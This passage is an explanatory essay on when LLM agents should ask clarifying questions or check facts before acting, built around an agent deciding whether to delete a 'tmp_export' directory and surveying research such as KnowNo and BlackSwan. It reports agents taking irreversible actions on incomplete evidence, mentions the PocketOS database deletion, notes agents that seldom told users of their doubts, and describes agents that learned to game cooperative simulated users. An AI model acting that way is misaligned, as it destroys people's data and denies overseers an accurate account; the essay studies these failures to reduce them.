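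The operator in Ask2Decide answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A real colleague would often say something useful, so Ask2Decide may underestimate the value of general questions. But there is a good reason for the rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that cooperative simulated users treat a general question as a cue to reveal the next detail. Agents trained with them quickly learned to just keep repeating that question, so the researchers used a stricter simulated user for training.

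The improvement from first to last plans depends on the agent being able to try again. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but still repaired many of its plans after the operator rejected them. By contrast, an agent that actually deletes `tmp_export` learns of its mistake only after the deletion, when the billing job fails.

### KnowNo: a calibrated threshold for asking

In most of these studies, the model itself decides when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical rule instead. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. It works as follows:

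1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five as in a multiple-choice question. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

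The threshold comes from a calibration set of *N* earlier scenarios, each labeled with the correct action. For each scenario, the program computes 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct action. If ε is the failure rate the user will accept, let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$-th smallest of these numbers. The threshold is $1 - \hat q$.

With 400 scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 10 percent, $\hat q$ is the 361st smallest number. If $\hat q$ is 0.88, the program keeps every option that scores at least 0.12. An agent that gave 0.72 to deleting `tmp_export` and 0.15 to moving it to another disk would ask the user, because the program keeps both options even though deletion scores much higher.

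Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction. If *C* is the set of options that remain, it guarantees that in a new scenario

$$P(\text{correct option} \in C) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

provided that the new scenario and the calibration scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution. The correct option's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of calibration scores. (The probability averages over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that, with 99 percent probability, the guarantee holds for the particular set they collected.) If the person always picks the correct option when it is on the list, the robot also chooses correctly at least that often.

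The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate, because inaccurate scores just lead to more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the method chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time with both PaLM-2L and the weaker GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67 percent of cases with PaLM-2L and 86 percent with GPT-3.5.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee can fail when the agent moves to a different environment. Suppose a developer calibrates the agent on 400 directories in training containers. The model gives deletion a score of 0.9 for every directory, and deletion is correct for 380 of them. With a 10 percent failure rate allowed, the threshold is 0.9, so deletion is always the only option left and the agent never asks. It is wrong 5 percent of the time, which is within the allowed rate. On live servers, 30 percent of directories that look the same might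 be in use. If the model still scores deletion at 0.9, the agent will delete them all without asking and be wrong 30 percent of the time.

Even in the containers, this agent would delete all 20 directories it should have kept. The guarantee limits the agent's average error rate, which doesn't account for how bad each mistake is.

The agent may also fail to ask about a hazard that nobody has thought of. Suppose the model's four options are all ways of deleting something, but the correct action is to wait until the billing job has run. The correct choice is then "an option not listed here". The agent asks about that option only if it scores above the threshold, and a model that hasn't considered a billing job is unlikely to score it highly. If several deletions score well, the agent asks only which directory to delete.

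The formula allows for such cases only if the calibration set contains them in the right proportion with the right labels. If the person who labelled the set didn't know about the billing jobs either, they would have recorded deletion as correct, and the guarantee would then cover only agreement with someone who made the same mistake. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the text given to the model must fully describe the objects in the environment, and that the person asked must answer faithfully. Their experiments mostly test vague requests, so they are better evidence about asking what the user wants than about asking for hidden facts.

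### How often agents ask in real use

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents, and reports that the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7 percent, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers had all chosen to have their sessions logged, so they may not be typical.

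Press reports of an Anthropic study suggest that its agent, Claude Code, asks more often when the work is harder. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that Claude Code paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Baumann and colleagues, whose sessions include many simple requests.

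Two studies describe the questions agents ask, but neither shows how often agents ask about facts that only a person knows. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), gather diagnostic information (21 percent) or clarify a vague request (13 percent). Some of the diagnostic questions may have been about such facts. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a smaller case, a project to speed up low-level code, in which the agent asked the human 35 structured questions. Of these, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop, so an agent can evidently ask many questions without looking for missing facts.

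### Interruptions and habitual approval

Answering a question takes the user's time, and waiting for the answer may delay the work. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. With a target success rate of 75 percent, it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. *Asking What Matters* warns that excess questions can also add irrelevant information to the agent's context. Most of the models in ClosureBench requested information they didn't need.

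A scaffold can reduce the waiting and repetition involved in asking the user. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with one tool for questions that require an answer and another for notices that don't. The robot also remembers settled answers so that it needn't ask again. An agent on a server could ask about `tmp_export` and look for space elsewhere in the meantime. It would need an answer before deleting anything there, since the user might read a notice too late. Remembered answers need a date, like the other entries in the agent's record.

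Frequent questions also make people less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to run a command, which isn't alarming by itself because most commands are safe. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused a clearly dangerous command shown in one permission request per session. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

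The company published these results to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline suggests that users are less likely to answer an agent's one important question properly if it also asks about every harmless command. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which may mean that they think harder about a few large decisions, or that plans more often need changing.

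### People who leave things out or don't know

Even an attentive person may not supply the missing fact. For Ask2Decide, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. They had the hidden facts in writing and could see whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7 percent of the time. Tests with such simulated users may therefore make asking look more effective than it is, so Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build the more realistic operator in their main experiment.

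Those participants had the answers, but a user who asks an agent to free disk space may never have met the accountant. If this user replies "no, nobody needs it", they may only mean that they don't know of anybody who does. The reply may therefore rest on a closed-world assumption, so the agent shouldn't store it as "known: nobody needs these files". A better entry would be "the user knows of nobody in engineering who needs them, and nobody has asked finance". The agent can also ask the user who would know.

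If the user says "I don't know", the fact stays unknown, and the agent has to ask someone else or choose an action that is acceptable either way.

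## What would justify confidence about an action's consequences

After an agent has run checks and asked questions, it still has to decide whether it knows enough to delete `tmp_export`. How sure it has to be depends on how useful the deletion would be and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How low the chance of harm has to be

Suppose deleting the directory saves 5 minutes if nobody needs it and costs 10,000 minutes (about a month of someone's working time) if somebody does. Leaving it alone is worth zero. If *p* is the chance that somebody needs it, the expected value of deleting it, in minutes, is

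$$V_{\text{delete}} = 5(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p$$

This is positive only if *p* is below 5/10,005, or about 1 in 2,000. Even if an agent is 97 percent sure the directory is disposable, the expected value of deleting it is about -295 minutes.

Now suppose a perfect check takes 0.1 minutes, and the agent deletes the directory only if the check finds that nobody needs it. Then

$$V_{\text{check}} = 5(1-p) - 0.1$$

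which is about +4.75 minutes at the same 97 percent. With these numbers, checking is better than deleting immediately unless *p* is below 1 in 100,000, and better than leaving the directory alone unless *p* is above 98 percent.

If a check catches only 90 percent of the directories that people need, the expected value falls to about -25 minutes, and the agent would do better to leave the directory alone. The check has to catch about 98.4 percent to break even. Two checks that each catch 90 percent would together catch 99 percent if their misses were independent. But listing the directory and searching the scheduled jobs would both miss an accountant who copies the files by hand, so together they may catch less than 99 percent.

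The 10,000 minutes is also a guess, because an agent that hasn't opened the directory doesn't know what it would destroy. If losses of 1,000 and 1,000,000 minutes seem equally likely, the average loss is 500,500 minutes, and the acceptable chance of harm drops to about 1 in 100,000.

An agent could justify a low estimate of the probability of harm if its observation of the relevant part of the environment was complete and still current, it had considered the possible kinds of harm and not only those that came to mind, and any base rate it used came from environments like the one it was acting in.

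### Observing the relevant part completely

An agent can be confident that nobody needs a directory if it has checked everything that would look different if somebody did. It doesn't have to see the rest of the server. A full listing of the directory justifies a local closed-world assumption, which is that any file not listed isn't directly inside the directory. The listing doesn't justify assuming that no scheduled job uses the directory, because such a job could be in an account the agent can't read.

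When a partly complete database can't answer a query completely, *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) finds narrower or broader queries that the database can answer completely. Although the agent can't completely answer "which jobs use `tmp_export`?", it can answer the narrower question "which of my account's jobs use it?"

A partial search can justify some confidence, depending on how much it covers. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody has reported a burglary. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence that there were no burglaries if 99 percent of residents replied than if 10 percent did. An agent that has searched 99 of 100 accounts on a server likewise has more reason for confidence than one that has searched 10. But this assumes that the unsearched accounts resemble the others, which may be false because administrators often restrict access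 to the accounts that handle billing.

An agent may also not know that its observation is incomplete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 tasks, such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. In some runs two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied how much the search tool revealed about the second one. Since the cancellation was irreversible and nothing showed which reservation the user meant, the agent should not have gone ahead. The table shows how often it went ahead anyway.

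| What the search returned when two records matched | Older models that acted | Three newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) were careful when the tool gave a clear sign of a second record. Without a sign, they acted about as often as when only one record existed. That was reasonable, because the tool's description gave them no reason to doubt that the list was complete. Zhao and colleagues also found this flaw in real lookup tools that developers connect to agents. About two in five of those that limit their results give no sign that more exist.

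They also prove that better reasoning can't solve this problem. If everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, the agent is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. For example, if every command on the server gives the same result whether or not the accountant copies the files, the agent will delete the directory equally often in both cases. Adding "be careful" to its prompt may make it delete the directory less often, but the reduction will be the same in both cases.

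A tool's designer can sometimes build in a check for what the agent can't see. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then changed the lookup to ask for a street address and return an account only if the address matched. Agents then completed about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer, and by design they could not reach the wrong account if the user gave the right street. A delete tool on the server could similarly search every account's jobs and refuse to run if any job named the directory.

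### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call the delay between checking a fact and relying on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) explains how it arises in Unix file systems. A program checks a file by its path and later uses the same path, which by then may lead to a different file. On the server, a program might replace `tmp_export` every afternoon with a new directory of the same name. If that happened after the agent listed the old directory but before it ran its delete command, the command would remove the new directory.

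The gap is especially long for agents because the model needs seconds or more to plan its next step. It can cause harm without anyone being careless or hostile. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives a formal condition for two agents, A and B, that share data:

$$t_{\text{read}}(A) < t_{\text{write}}(B) < t_{\text{write}}(A)$$

Agent A reads a value, agent B changes it, and A then acts on the old value. In the running example, the agent listed `tmp_export` at 14:05, somebody wrote `billing_input.csv` to it at 14:31, and the agent was ready to delete the directory at 14:40.

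How quickly a directory listing becomes too old depends on how often things change. If somebody starts using a directory like this once every 30 days on average, the chance of it happening within 35 minutes is about 1 in 1,200, which is above the limit of 1 in 2,000. The chance reaches that limit after about 22 minutes, even if nothing else could go wrong. Twenty seconds after a new listing, the chance is about 1 in 130,000, so the agent should list the directory again immediately before deleting it.

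Agents can't be relied on to notice by themselves that text they read earlier is out of date. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave three models 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. Right after a model read a key document, the researchers changed the text, so the model's context held an outdated version. The models could read the document again, but they gave the current answer to only 15 to 24 of the 40 questions. Notifying them that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. When the scaffold updated or removed the outdated text in the context, all three models got all 40 right.

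The models had no particular reason to expect documents to change while they were reading, so this tests the scaffold as much as the models. The version Liu and colleagues tested detects changes made through one editing tool. They suggest monitoring the file system itself if other programs can write to the files.

Checking again shortens the time between the check and the action but doesn't eliminate it. Jiang and colleagues point out that operating systems often combine the two in one operation, or keep a reference to the object itself instead of looking it up by name. An agent could approximate this by renaming `tmp_export` before inspecting it. Programs that look for the old name then can't add files, so the final listing is less likely to become outdated, though a program that already has a file open there can still write to it. A job that needs the directory will fail, but the files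 will still exist.

An agent's record of facts should therefore store the strength of the evidence separately from its age. *EA-Graph* (2026), a system for coding agents, grades each fact as unknown, partial or proven, and separately as fresh or stale. A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest fact it depends on, and the system gives no answer if any of those facts is stale. Under this rule, the listing from 14:05 was proven but stale by 14:40, so it could not support the deletion.

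### Considering more than the harms that come to mind

An agent can meet both of these conditions for every question it asks and still fail to ask the question that matters. It could confirm that `tmp_export` exists, that its account may delete it, and that the disk is full. All three facts support the deletion, but they would also be true if the directory held the only copy of the billing data.

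Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that agents should look for evidence against an action instead. In their example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BlackSwan, works in these steps:

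1. The agent proposes an action that would change something, and the scaffold holds it back.
2. The model states what the action should achieve.
3. It lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It has to finish this list before it looks at anything new, so that it can't choose only the worries it expects to dismiss.
4. It tests each one with read-only commands and marks it true, false or deferred, where "deferred" means that it couldn't settle the matter.
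5. If any is true, the agent drafts a different action. Otherwise the scaffold carries out the original one.

BlackSwan completed 84.7 percent of AppWorld's harder tasks. The best earlier method, which looks for evidence in favour of an action, completed 69.8 percent. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the direction of the search and whether the agent wrote its list in advance. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

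| What the agent looked for | List written before checking | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for evidence against the action made almost no difference unless the agent had first written down its suspicions. The results are percentages of completed tasks, though, and Abrich's experiments show that AppWorld's tests miss some side effects.

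Oh and colleagues let the agent act despite deferred suspicions because they have in mind things like a network failure, which the agent can discover only by acting. But on the server, BlackSwan would also defer the suspicion "An accountant copies these files every quarter", since no command can settle it, and would then delete the directory. Before an irreversible action, the agent should instead ask the user about any deferred suspicion that concerns a person.

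The list may also be incomplete. Suppose a company reviews its past accidents and finds that the agent's list would have covered four in five of them. Even if every check on the list is perfect, a clean result then lowers the chance of harm from 3 percent to only about 0.6 percent, which is 12 times the target of 1 in 2,000. To reach that target, the list would have to cover about 98.4 percent of the risk. An agent can't estimate this coverage by examining its own list, so it needs a record of accidents that somebody else compiled.

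### Base rates from similar environments

Instead of investigating each directory, an agent could rely on how often similar deletions have caused harm. But showing that a rate is below 1 in 2,000 takes a lot of data, even if nothing has ever gone wrong. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* harmless deletions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

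By the statistical rule of three, *n* cases without harm give 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below 3/*n*. Being that confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 deletions if none causes harm and about 9,500 if one does.

Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After 100 harmless deletions, for example, the upper limit is 3 percent because 100 cases are too few to rule out that rate of harm, but the actual rate may be lower.

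The 6,000 cases also have to be harmless in fact, independent of each other and comparable with the present one.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and for how long, before accepting a report of none. An agent usually stops observing within minutes of a deletion. If a nightly billing job needed the deleted data, the job will fail that night, and the accountant may not notice for three months. A record of "no errors in 6,000 deletions" would therefore be weak evidence that the deletions were harmless unless somebody had checked for later effects.

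Cases are not independent if they share a cause. If one program created 6,000 temporary directories on one server, a job that reads one of them probably reads the others too. Deleting all 6,000 could therefore provide little more evidence than deleting one.

Whether cases are comparable depends on how broadly the agent defines the group. Suppose people needed 1 in 10,000 of the temporary directories in training containers, 3 percent of those on this company's servers, and both of the last two directories named `tmp_export`. The agent could delete the directory without checking at the first rate but not at the second, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The directories on the company's servers are the most relevant group with enough data. An agent whose expectations come from disposable containers is in effect using the first rate without knowing it.

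### Safe in every possible state

These conditions are easier to meet under some standards than others. The strictest standard would permit an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with what the agent has observed. Databases with missing values use a similar idea called certain answers. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of complete databases that the incomplete one could represent, then

$$\text{certain}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, t \mid \forall D \in \mathcal{D} : t \in D \,\}$$

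An entry *t* is certain if it appears in the query's answer for every possible state of the database. *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) notes that this definition can be too restrictive, because some queries have no certain answers. Similarly, the agent cannot be certain that deleting `tmp_export` is safe. However many commands it runs, there remains a possible state in which a person needs the files and left no trace on the server.

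Computing certain answers is also coNP-hard in general, according to *Uncertainty Annotated Databases* (2019), so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. In practice, database programs often pick the most likely complete version of the data and ignore the rest, much as an agent does when it treats a default as a fact.

Zhao and colleagues propose a more practical version that applies only to the claims a request depends on, such as "only one reservation matches this name". An agent may act if, for each claim, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled it, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agent has to look or ask however unlikely a mistake is, whereas under the expected-value calculation it can skip a check when the chance of harm is below 1 in 100,000. Somebody still has to decide which claims count. If "nobody needs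 these files" isn't included, the agent can meet this standard and still delete the billing data.

### Safe with high probability

A weaker standard requires only that the action is very likely to be safe. As a step in this direction, *Counting Problems over Incomplete Databases* (2019) suggests counting the possible versions of a database in which an answer holds, which shows how close the answer is to certain.

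Merely counting the possibilities would mislead the agent, because they aren't equally likely. Suppose that another account's job, the accountant and a lawyer's order to preserve the files could each make the deletion harmful, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of being real. The deletion is safe in only one of the eight combinations, but that combination has a probability of 0.99³, or about 97 percent.

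That is still far below the required 99.95 percent. A language model can easily write "99.95 percent", but showing that such statements are accurate would take thousands of comparable cases with known outcomes. This is the same problem as with base rates, because no such cases exist for an unusual directory on a particular company's server.

### Safe because reversible

An agent that can undo an action doesn't need to know as much before taking it. Suppose the agent moves `tmp_export` to another disk with plenty of room. This takes 2 minutes. If somebody needs the files, they spend an hour finding out what happened and moving them back. The expected value is

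$$V_{\text{move}} = 5(1-p) - 60p - 2$$

At *p* = 3 percent, moving the directory without any check saves about 1 minute on average, so it is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 1 in 22, which is roughly 90 times the limit for deletion.

Abdelwahab recommends that people who design such systems take the same approach, making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Since the PocketOS incident, deletions through Railway's API have had the same 48-hour undo window as those in its dashboard, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

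But the agent may not have observed whether an action is reversible, as at PocketOS. Even the hosting company was wrong about this at first. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the company initially indicated it could recover neither the database nor the backups, then restored the data, apparently in full.

Moving the directory back also doesn't reverse everything that happened in the meantime, such as customers receiving their invoices late because the billing job failed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore counts an action as irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would cost too much.

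Somebody also has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. A 48-hour window is long enough for a nightly job to fail, but not for an accountant who visits once a quarter to find the error. The agent can help by telling people what it has done, but agents often don't. When Zhao and colleagues made an action reversible for 13 older agents, the agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted despite a count of two matching records, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

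### When a default is good enough

Applying these conditions to every command would stop most work, and because of the frame problem even a careful agent has to rely on some defaults.

On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without verification, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much.

Many mistakes also take little time to fix. If an agent could rebuild a deleted cache in 5 minutes, a perfect check that takes 0.1 minutes is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is above 2 percent. Below that, the agent should act on its default assumption without checking, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

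Most agent actions may be closer to this case than to the deletion of billing data. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 percent of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. If each check takes six seconds, checking every call would take about 1,660 hours, while checking only those that appeared irreversible would take about 13.

This is a good argument against checking everything, but it gives little reason to trust defaults about irreversible actions, because it depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls from limited context, and warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses. A model that mistakes a live volume for a staging one could also misclassify its deletion as harmless. An agent that hasn't established whether it can undo an action should therefore treat the action as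 irreversible.

The agent should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In the table, every action saves 5 minutes if it is safe.

| Situation | Cost if wrong, in minutes | Acceptable chance of harm | Harmless cases needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache the agent can rebuild | 5 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Files that someone can restore in an hour | 60 | 1 in 13 | 38 |
| The only copy of one person's work | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
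| The only copy of the work of 20 people | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | About 120,000 |

For the last two rows, past experience will rarely be enough. The agent has to observe the relevant facts, ask someone who knows them, or choose an action that it can undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an irreversible step early in a task can do more harm than its immediate damage, because it limits the corrections available later. For example, if the agent deletes an old backup to make room and then damages the original, it can no longer use that backup to repair it.

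The expected-value calculation also counts a minute saved for one person as equal to a minute lost by another. A user may reasonably accept a small risk to their own files to save time. If the files belong to the finance department, the user saves the 5 minutes and finance bears the whole risk without agreeing to it. The agent therefore has a reason to ask finance before deleting anything, even when the expected value is positive.
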